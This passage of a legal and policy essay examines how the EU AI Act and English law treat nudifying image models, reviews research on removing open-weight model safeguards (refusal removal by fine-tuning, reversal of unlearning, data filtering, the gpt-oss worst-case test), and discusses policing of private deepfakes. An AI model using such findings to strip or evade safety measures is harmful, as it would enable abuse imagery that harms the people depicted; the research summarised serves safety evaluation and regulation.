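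If a user can get round a refusal by rewording a request, the provider has to allow for it. The same is probably true if users can switch off a downloaded image program's filter by changing one setting, in which case a developer whose only protection is such a filter would have inadequate safeguards. Further training alters the model's weights, so it looks more like a significant technical modification. But Hawkins and colleagues found that it can take fifteen minutes, and a user who downloads somebody else's altered version needs no technical skill. Whether further training counts as significant would therefore depend on whether a regulator measured the change to the model or the effort involved. Measuring the change is closer to the wording of the recital, while measuring the effort would make it nearly impossible to release a capable image model openly unless its safeguards survived retraining.

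The recital also says providers should correct their measures when they observe or hear of circumvention, without repeating the exception for significant modifications. The corrections required must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. For an open-weight model, that probably means asking hosts to remove altered versions and strengthening the next release. It would be odd to read this passage as also lowering the standard before release, because a developer that knows it won't be able to fix a model later has more reason to take care beforehand.

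The EU and English rules also cover slightly different material. Recital 12 excludes pictures in which the intimate parts aren't visible, but under English law an image can qualify when those parts are covered only by underwear. A tool that puts women in realistic underwear might therefore be lawful in France but count as a generator in England. The EU ban also extends to audio, such as a cloned voice in a sexual recording, while the English offence covers only images.

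### Open-source releases and home users

The AI Act mostly exempts free and open-source systems, which spares people who share their software from obligations designed for businesses. But the exemption has never covered the practices that Article 5 prohibits, and the new ban is part of Article 5. The ban therefore applies equally to developers who give nudifying programs away and those who sell them. That makes sense, because the harm to the people depicted is the same whether or not the program is free, and an exemption would have been easy to exploit.

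The AI Act calls a person who uses an AI system a "deployer", but excludes anyone using it for a personal, non-professional activity. So a man who makes an intimate deepfake at home and keeps it to himself doesn't break the Act. Recital 12 also covers deployers who deliberately bypass a system's safeguards, but this applies to professional users, such as a studio that makes sexual deepfakes for sale.

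The difference exists because the AI Act is largely a product safety law. Such laws control what businesses put on the market and how professionals use it, and inspectors enforce them by examining products and company records. They were never meant for searching homes. Recital 15 notes that the same conduct may also be a crime, and the legislators left private users to national criminal law, which in most member states doesn't punish private deepfakes of adults. In Case B, a country that still uses the 2011 exception can allow a person to make a realistic abuse image for private use, while the AI Act forbids companies to supply that person with a system intended for making such images.

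The AI Act is also an awkward fit for small modifiers because Article 5 prohibits AI *systems*. The Act's original recitals explain that a model is only a component, which becomes a system when somebody adds other parts such as a user interface. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so the legislators evidently thought the ban could reach them. But a developer that published only the weights could argue that it had not released a system, and the maker of an add-on file would have an even stronger argument. Article 5 will be easier to enforce against a website that runs the file for its visitors.

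A system also counts as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, though the supplier needn't charge for it. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, occasional supplies by hobbyists don't normally count. The ban may therefore not cover someone who uploads one add-on for fun, but it probably covers someone who publishes hundreds and collects donations.

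### The developer, the hobbyist and the host

Suppose a company releases the weights of a general image model. A hobbyist trains an add-on for it that produces nudes of his neighbour, and he tells nobody. Another hobbyist makes a similar add-on of an actress and publishes it on a model-sharing site.

The company is in little danger in England, because a reasonable person wouldn't think a general model was made to generate fake nudes unless the company had promoted it that way. The EU rule is stricter because it doesn't depend on what the model is for. The company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and it could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable after Hawkins and colleagues' counts included variants of well-known open models. If training the two add-ons was a significant modification, the company would still have a good answer to a complaint about them, unless the unaltered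 model produced the same pictures.

A hobbyist who tells nobody about his model has probably committed a serious crime in England but hasn't broken the AI Act. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes systems for one's own use, but it treats someone as a provider only if he does this under his own name or trademark, and a hobbyist hiding a file on his laptop has no product to name.

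The site is protected in both places until it learns what it is storing. The British exemption covers any service available over the internet, so it applies to model repositories as well as to companies that provide connections. A host doesn't commit either tool offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know at the time that the file was a generator, and if it promptly removes the file or disables access to it once it does know. These sections don't require it to search for generators. But a site that had created a category for nude models of actresses would struggle to prove ignorance, and one that ran the add-on for visitors would be doing more than storing it.

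In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives hosts a similar protection and requires them to let people report illegal content. Whether an add-on is illegal content may depend on who uploaded it. If the uploader wasn't acting commercially, the AI Act doesn't forbid the upload, and the host would have to remove the file only if some other law forbade it. The Commission has started with larger distributors and is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

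| | English section 46A (child abuse images; not yet in force) | English section 66I (fake nudes of adults) | EU AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general image model | Not an offence on the natural reading of "for use" | Unlikely to be an offence unless promoted for nudes | Unlawful if forbidden material is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate |
| Hobbyist who adapts a model and tells nobody | Offence to adapt it and to keep it | Offence to adapt it, but not to keep it | Not covered |
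| Site hosting an adapted model | Exempt until it knows, then must remove it promptly | Exempt until it knows, then must remove it promptly | Not covered as a mere host; the Digital Services Act may require removal |

### Objections to targeting the model

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported the EU ban during the negotiations. It argued that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address the spread of sexual deepfakes on platforms rather than their creation. It also wanted the law to require systems to ask for consent before depicting any real person. The legislators accepted this only in part. Under recital 12, a system intended for intimate images must come with a way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent. Providers of other systems need only reasonable safeguards.

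AlgorithmWatch's broader demand would do little about local models, because a user could falsely confirm to a program on their own computer that the person depicted had consented. The narrower rule has more effect, because a company can't reliably collect the consent of people whose photographs it never sees. Applied strictly, the rule makes it very hard to offer a downloadable program intended to make realistic nudes of real people, even to users who have everyone's consent.

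Critics can argue that the ban goes too far because it restricts lawful sexual expression to stop other people's abuse. In recital 14, the legislators answered that the ban is closely tailored. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows anything the person depicted has agreed to, and requires only reasonable measures from providers whose systems have other purposes. This answer is convincing for providers of general models, if regulators don't treat every successful retraining as proof that the safeguards were inadequate. It is less convincing for small makers of adult software, who must build a consent system they may not be able to afford or operate.

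The objection that possession offences punish people for what they or others might do later also applies to offences involving tools. It is weakest against suppliers, because publishing a model trained to make nude images of a named woman is much like supplying the flamethrower in Simester and von Hirsch's example. A man who adapts a model for his own use supplies nobody, and punishing him before he makes a picture depends on predicting what he will do. His twenty photographs of the neighbour make that prediction fairly safe, but he might still delete the add-on unused. Ferzan would say the state should be able to take it from him without convicting him.

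Section 46A goes furthest, because it will punish people who merely possess a model that somebody else adapted. There is a good reason for this when the modifier trained it on photographs of abuse or on the face of one of the 128 named victims. The file exists because somebody exploited those children, and each new owner can use it to put them in new scenes. That reason doesn't apply to a generator trained on drawings, or on adult pornography and innocent pictures of children. The case for banning possession of these models rests on disputed evidence that such images lead to abuse, and on the fact that police can prove a file is on a disk more easily than they can prove what its owner did with it.

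## Do safeguards hold on the user's own machine?

Whether a developer has broken the EU's new ban can depend on whether its safeguards were adequate. Once a determined user has the weights, they can get past both external safeguards, such as filters, and those built into the weights. Tamper resistance is a measure of the effort this takes, which ranges from changing a setting to many hours of computing with training material that is hard to find.

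### Filters and refusals

Many external filters are small models that recognise forbidden requests or pictures. A developer can build one separately and use it with several models, which costs far less than changing how the main model learns. Local users can trivially disable even an accurate filter, so it has no tamper resistance to measure, but Casper and colleagues still think filters are worth releasing with open-weight models.

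Refusals are harder to remove than safeguards outside the model because they are trained into the weights. After the main training run, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. This takes examples, human raters and some care, since too much refusal training makes the model turn down harmless requests. But refusal training mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so further training can bring back the old behaviour without teaching the model anything new.

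*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, tested 21 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 configurations of each kind per model. It graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because crude retraining can produce a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its knowledge. Without this limit, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

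Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under the tampering that worked best on it. Larger models were no more resistant, scoring 0.86 (32 billion weights) and 0.93 (70 billion weights) in a smaller trial. Training on harmless material also raised the scores, so someone modifying a model can weaken its refusals by accident.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to make refusals more durable, for example by simulating an attacker during training and adjusting the weights until the attack fails. This takes extra computing and expertise, and it can damage the model. Researchers who propose such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers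 attack them.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models with 8 billion weights each. Four of the defences left two of the models almost as harmful, on average, as with no defence. Two others destroyed most of the general ability of two models, yet attackers could still make those models comply. The remaining defence lowered one model's average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower the other two models' scores. A version released by its inventors did somewhat better in the worst case, but scored about 0.18 on the test of general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

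The defences worked better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one method's settings, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another model still scored 0.41. Such a mild attack looks more like a careless choice of data by an honest modifier than a deliberate attempt to remove safeguards, so this research may do more to prevent accidents than to stop abuse.

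Further training can also reverse unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to do this. It adds that developers can suppress concepts such as violence or abuse inside a model, but people with the skill to fine-tune it can often restore them.

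### Leaving harmful material out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents relevant to biological weapons removed. They measured success with questions on related biology that are harmless in themselves.

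The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed this step. A small classifier could then clear flagged documents that were harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

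O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. It has the same purpose as refusal training and had earlier proved one of the more tamper-resistant alternatives. The two methods protected the models about equally well before any tampering. The researchers then trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. They estimated that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected only after the main training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous.

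A filtered model could use dangerous information that appeared in the request itself, but a circuit-broken model usually couldn't. Combining the two methods protected against retraining and against supplied information separately, but no model resisted an attacker who used both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety techniques, adds that a model may get the missing knowledge from online search tools. O'Brien and colleagues argue, however, that a user who can search for the information could read it without the model's help.

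The ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be the bigger obstacle. The research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That would stop most home users, but a capable team could alter the model and publish it for everyone else.

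Filtering also suits some harms better than others. The weapon instructions in Case C depend on knowledge found in a small share of documents, while encouraging someone to hurt themselves, as in Case D, is a behaviour that requires no special facts. Researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes makes models easier to manipulate with hostile prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, but that this doesn't apply to precise technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

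Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, it cut several biology datasets by about half and removed some hazardous material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biological skill. Perhaps the remaining half of the data was enough to teach the subject.

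Later work has tried to make filtering more precise and durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, already rely mainly on filtering. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether findings about language models also apply to biological models.

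Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out the fifth of a text collection most related to it. As well as filtering, they made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents at every fiftieth training step. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as a model trained on the whole collection.

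| Protection | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing individual medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine throughout training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the attacker's effort about 3 times greater for the smaller model and 20 times greater for the larger one, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. After nearly eight times as much retraining, the larger model still did worse on medical questions than one protected only by removing documents. But two million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text.

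The results also depend heavily on the test. Glarou and Jaggi needed 100,000 tokens to undo ordinary document filtering, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. The subjects and model sizes differed, but how failure was measured probably mattered too. A model can learn to predict the next word of a medical paper partly by picking up its style and vocabulary, which should be easier than learning to answer questions about the facts. A claim that a safeguard lasts for a certain number of steps or tokens means little unless the developer explains what counted as failure.

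### Abilities the model can put back together

Filtering text works best when a dangerous ability depends on rare facts, but image models can combine common things they have learned separately. A model that has seen horses and astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse, and a model that has seen both children and adult nudity may be able to combine those. Removing every abuse image from the training data is right for other reasons, but it doesn't reliably prevent a model from producing the images in Case B. The child-protection group Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

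In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering children out of a model's training data works as a safeguard. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and examined how hard it was to get such a picture from a model trained on the filtered data.

The best of more than twenty automatic detection methods found about 94% of the pictures containing children in one collection, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without any. Filtering 34 million pictures with this method took eight data-centre graphics cards nine days and still left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children. The same cards would need almost a year and a half to filter two billion pictures, the size of a collection that developers have commonly used. A large company could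 afford that, but a small developer might not be able to.

To measure protection, Creţu and colleagues added up the work a malicious user would have to do:

effort = time to alter the model + (time to make and check one image × number of images needed)

If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the number of images needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* is at least 0.95. With ordinary requests and no alteration, the two filtered models took 12 and 9 attempts. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of roughly 23% per attempt. The children in the pictures also looked about seven years older than those drawn by unfiltered models. Filtering made some difference, but at a few seconds per image, the extra attempts took the user very little time.

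Altering the models removed most of that protection. After brief further training, one filtered model took one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other took no more. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted a model to depict a particular child.

Creţu and colleagues then asked whether a perfect filter would do better. They took an existing image model and a cartoon character invented after its training, which the model couldn't have seen. The unaltered model could not draw the character, but after a little further training it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models". Their models were small and glasses are only a stand-in, but the researchers expect filtering to be less effective with larger collections and more powerful models.

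Filtering works much less well for these images than for biology because an attacker can more easily replace what was removed. Ordinary pictures are easy to find, and an image model needs few of them, whereas good technical data on pathogens is scarce and expensive. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out biology data caused no loss in other areas, but one of the image models trained without pictures of children became worse at drawing playgrounds, and filtering also made it harder to get pictures of young women.

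In Case A, the intimate deepfake, the user can supply the face, so the main thing a developer can leave out of the training data is nudity. The developer of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that an automatic filter had marked as highly explicit, but other researchers still obtained explicit images from the model. Another team removed all pictures of people from the training data and then couldn't get the model to draw people, but few users would want a general image model with that limitation.

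### Marks in the output

Marks may show that a machine made a picture, or which model made it, but they don't stop anyone making one. Some are labels in the file's data, and others are invisible patterns that software can detect. Marking is a modest burden for the developer, but a local user can run the model without the labelling program. Tse and colleagues add that users can strip marks built into the weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, people can remove, forge or degrade such signals with fairly simple processing. These are general judgements, without a durability figure comparable to those for filtering.

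A mark on a private output matters only if the file leaks or somebody finds it. The mark could then help the person depicted show that the picture is fake. A fingerprint that survived modification could also help a court decide which developer's model produced the picture, which is otherwise hard when the user has deleted the model.

Reliable marks would also make it easier to tell generated abuse images from photographs of real children, the difficulty that troubled Judge Lee in *Anderegg*. Marks that users can remove or forge could make it harder. A missing mark wouldn't show that a picture is a photograph, because someone might have removed it, and an offender could add a forged mark to a photograph of real abuse to make it look generated. Police would need other evidence in both situations.

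### Testing a release by assuming a malicious user

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so a useful safety test has to cover what other people could turn it into. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, the infrastructure for advanced training, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

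The researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing, and its refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero while its general ability held up. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking exercises. The released model had scored zero on one biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer, but the retrained model did better than human experts, so the refusals had hidden an ability without removing it. The retrained model remained well below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

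OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that it had rated below its "High" risk level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the others. In outside tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two performed about equally. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity even after this training. OpenAI also found that, on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the retrained model's level.

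This test is more demanding than checking whether the released version refuses, and OpenAI assumed an attacker far better equipped than a hobbyist. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the result shows only what one team achieved with 2025 methods, and attackers can later use better methods on the same weights. Newer open-weight models are also far more capable, so each needs its own test.

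When developers judge a model against what is already available, each release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if every release looks acceptable. They also want tests to cover the effects of quantisation.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that other developers often leave unclear whom they are guarding against. Zhang proposes that, before testing, they describe the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues covered skill, infrastructure and money fairly well but did not specify how much time the attacker had. For an image model, the most relevant attacker is much less capable. The worst user in Case A may have only a home graphics card, a free evening and some photographs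 of a colleague, and a developer could easily imitate him in testing.

### What "state of the art" could mean for an image model

Under the EU rule, whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on the state of the art, and international assessments of it are cautious. Bengio and colleagues call risk mitigation for open-weight models "immature", though they think filtering training data may be more robust than changes made after training. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached a similar view after a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They consider careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but warn that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. They regard the science on child safety as comparatively mature, and think the main obstacles there are a lack of common standards, limited adoption and how easily users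 can remove safeguards.

For an open-weight image model, "state of the art" could refer to a result or to a set of practices. The result Creţu and colleagues suggest is that altering the model to produce forbidden images should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. No safeguard described here comes close, so requiring that result would in effect forbid the open release of capable image models.

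The standard is achievable if it is read as a set of practices. A careful developer would check the training data against databases of known abuse images and remove any matches. It would avoid combining pictures of children with adult sexual material, and would probably remove most of the sexual material, since that helps with both Case A and Case B and is a smaller loss than a model that can't draw children. The developer would train the finished model not to produce sexual images of real people and supply a filter that is on by default. Before release, it would count how many attempts an ordinary user needs to get a forbidden picture from the unaltered model, repeat the count after a short round of further training, and publish both figures.

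The count for the unaltered model is the better basis for judging the developer, because current techniques can make a real difference to it. The count after retraining would mostly reflect the limits of the whole field, but it would let regulators and other developers notice when someone does better. Glarou and Jaggi have tested suppression during training only on small language models. If it also worked for images, a developer that ignored it would find it harder to argue that its safeguards were up to date.

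## Can rules on private use be enforced?

Once a user has got past a model's safeguards, the law is the main outside restraint left, and the police can't enforce it if they don't know a harmful file exists. They usually find out because the user sent the file to somebody, stored it with an online service or came under suspicion for something else.

### From an Instagram message to a search

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, Steven Anderegg allegedly sent several of his images to a 15-year-old boy by direct message on Instagram. Instagram reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, which passed a tip to law enforcement. Investigators then found the images and prompts on his devices. Prosecutors say he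 made thousands of pictures, but he was caught because of the few he sent.

American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse images they know about, but it doesn't require them to look. Many look anyway, mostly by hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and two different files almost never produce the same one. The service compares the hash of each upload with a list of hashes from known abuse images, so nobody has to open the file. Changing one pixel changes an ordinary hash completely, so services also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which are similar for similar-looking pictures and can therefore match resized copies.

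*United States v. Braun* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, describes how a match can lead to a search. In September 2020, NCMEC received four reports from Microsoft and Google about just two images uploaded from one internet address. It traced the address to a small Wisconsin town, and state investigators subpoenaed the subscriber's name, Peter Braun. An agent looked at the images in January and applied for a warrant in March. Officers found the images at Braun's home, and he received three years in prison for possession. They also found discs that he had allegedly recorded during online contact with young girls, which led to a new federal charge.

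Courts disagree about whether an agent needs a warrant to open a matched file that no employee of the service has looked at. Two federal appeals courts have said no and two have said yes. One of the stricter courts added that the match alone would probably justify a warrant, so the disagreement may delay the police but shouldn't often make them lose the case.

Hash matching can't detect an image that a local model has just made, because no list contains it. Anderegg's images were new too, so unless somebody had already reported them, Instagram probably found them another way, perhaps through a complaint or a classifier, a program that judges what an unfamiliar image shows. The lists grow as new images are identified. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026,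 compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. But the foundation can only identify images that somebody has put online. *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (Penman, 2026) describes British proposals to stop people re-uploading intimate images of adults. These rely on digital fingerprints and have the same limit.

A user may also upload a file accidentally, since many phones and computers copy folders to cloud storage automatically. In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), a man argued that Dropbox had violated his constitutional rights by alerting NCMEC to abuse images in his account. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June*, the Seventh Circuit rejected the argument because he had accepted Dropbox's terms of service. A user who generates images locally and never uploads them has not accepted such terms for the files on his own disk.

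### When the police come for something else

Stalking and domestic abuse cases are a likely way for private deepfakes to be discovered, because police who search a stalker's computer may find pictures he never sent. Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Jakob Ward stalked his childhood friend Paris Shears with fake accounts, threatening packages and AI-generated intimate images, while supporting her as she confided in him about the harassment. DNA evidence identified him.

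In 2024 an English court ordered a convicted sex offender not to use AI image generators, including Stable Diffusion, without police permission. Officers already supervise such offenders and can check their devices during visits. American border officers may search a traveller's phone or laptop without a warrant, but in the 2024 financial year they searched only about 47,000 devices among more than 400 million travellers.

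Payments also leave records. In Operation Cumberland, announced in February 2025, police in 19 countries investigated customers of a Danish man who sold access to AI-generated abuse images. They identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Police could investigate the customers of someone who sells adapted models in the same way, but a user who trains his own add-on or downloads a free one would not appear in any sales records.

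Partners and repair technicians also find files, as the *Mecham* case and the Reddit posts studied by Le and Döring showed, and must then decide whether to report what they found. A partner may fear the consequences for the family, and may not know that making the image was a crime.

Even when the police have a suspect, they may struggle to get the file. In England, the ordinary power to obtain a search warrant for a home covers only offences that the Crown Court can try. That excludes creating an intimate deepfake of an adult but includes adapting a model to make such images, so the new tool offence may help police mainly by letting them get a warrant. The disk may also be encrypted. English police can order a suspect to unlock it, and refusing carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving indecent images of children. Someone who has made deepfakes only of adults could therefore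 risk a longer sentence for refusing than for making them. American courts disagree about whether forcing someone to reveal a password violates the right against self-incrimination.

### How often do prosecutors charge creation alone?

There appears to be no public national figure for prosecutions under section 66E, the English offence of creating an intimate deepfake of an adult. West Midlands Police, one of the largest forces in the country, had recorded no offences of creating or requesting such an image by 28 February 2026, but both offences had taken effect only three weeks earlier, which is too soon to show much. Earlier figures are missing partly because police had no category for deepfakes. Cleveland Police told one enquirer that it had no separate crime type for them before 6 February.

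The figures for sharing intimate images, or threatening to, are better and give a rough idea of what to expect. The domestic abuse charity Refuge obtained data from police forces in England and Wales, which had recorded 21,905 such offences between July 2021 and February 2026. Of these, 1,047 (4.8%) had led to a charge or summons, according to Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026). Police charged nobody in 56% of the cases where they had identified a suspect.

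West Midlands Police recorded 904 offences of sharing or threatening to share in the year to June 2025, and 20 of them led to a charge. In 402 cases, about 44%, officers had a suspect but the victim didn't support further action. In another 192, the victim did support it but the evidence was too weak. If a deepfake is never shared, no recipient can give evidence and there is no published copy. The person depicted may first hear of it from the police, and she may well prefer not to go to court over a picture that only one man has seen. The charging rate for creation alone could easily be even lower, unless the police find the file on a seized computer, which makes proof fairly simple.

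Police have also struggled to investigate images made with hosted tools. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several investigations into images made with Grok stalled because officers couldn't identify suspects, obtain data from X or pursue people abroad. In October a campaign group, a women's legal charity and a law firm made a formal complaint about systemic failings in how police investigate image-based abuse, drawing on testimony from more than 100 survivors (#NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*).

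Australia's first federal prosecution over adult deepfakes included counts of creating or altering sexual material, but the defendant hadn't kept his work private. William Yeates altered a teenager's graduation photograph, and the result appeared on several X accounts, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). The judge sentenced him to two years and three months but released him without immediate imprisonment (Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026)). Bailie's comparison for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), explains that the federal law punishes sending such material and treats having created it as an aggravating factor. If Yeates had shown the picture to nobody, that law wouldn't have applied. South Australia has since made creation an offence in itself.

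South Korean police arrested 682 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers, which shows that police can pursue these cases in large numbers when they make them a priority. The total doesn't separate people who only made or watched deepfakes from people who shared them in Telegram groups, where the police were looking. The Busan conviction over generated images of children remains a rare example of a case that didn't involve distribution.

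### What a licence can do

A developer can also forbid harmful uses by contract, through an acceptable-use policy (a list of banned uses) attached to the model or written into its licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 106 of the 500 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy. Permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use a model for any purpose, covered 61.4% of the models.

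A usage policy can conflict with a model's licence. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but it released most of them under Apache 2.0, and the model cards don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues note that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use and doesn't require the user to accept anything, so there is little legal room for the policy to take effect.

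A developer could instead write the ban into a custom licence. Software companies usually enforce licences through copyright, because a user who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the program and becomes an infringer. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that this probably fails for model weights, because copyright requires a human author and weights are likely to count as functional objects. No court has settled the point. If copyright fails, the developer would have to rely on contract law, which requires some sign that the user agreed to the terms. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without drawing attention to them, and someone who gets the model from a friend may never have seen the terms.

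A developer with a valid contract can enforce it only if it learns of the breach, and a man who makes a deepfake in private has no reason to report himself. If the developer did find out, it could ask a court to order him to stop, or claim compensation for its own loss, which would be close to nothing. The woman in the deepfake is the person wronged, but she isn't a party to the contract and in most cases couldn't sue on it.

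Licences matter more for businesses, which have lawyers and reputations and use the models in public. Chae and colleagues accept that developers will struggle to detect breaches, and suggest other measures, such as making people acknowledge safety information before they download a model, letting users flag misuse, and having hosts remove models with a documented record of misuse. These could reduce the supply of models made for abuse, but they wouldn't show how people use models in private.

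### Could the device do the reporting?

Finding private files systematically would require searching people's own devices. Apple came closest. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would do the matching, and Apple would learn nothing until an account had about thirty matches. An employee would then look at the pictures and, if they did show abuse, report the account to NCMEC. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

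Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching program from existing iPhone software and produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Many security researchers and civil liberties groups had objections that would apply even if the plan worked perfectly. A phone that searches photographs for one kind of forbidden picture can search for others, and a government could demand that Apple add political material to the list. The phone would also search without suspicion of its owner, whereas the police needed a warrant to enter Braun's home. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year it adopted much of its critics' argument, telling a campaign group that scanning private data would give thieves a new target and invite demands to search for other things.

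Apple's system would have missed every file in the four cases because it checked only for known images, and only when the owner was uploading them. To find new images on a disk, a device would have to run a classifier over every file and report what it found to somebody else.

British politicians are now proposing classifiers on devices, mainly for a different purpose. In September 2026 the government announced a law to make technology companies prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026)). Child safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning (Stanciuc's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026)). Much of the support comes from concern about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a child's nude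 pictures. By October, sextortion reports to a British service for under-18s had passed the 2025 total, and 95% involved boys (IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*).

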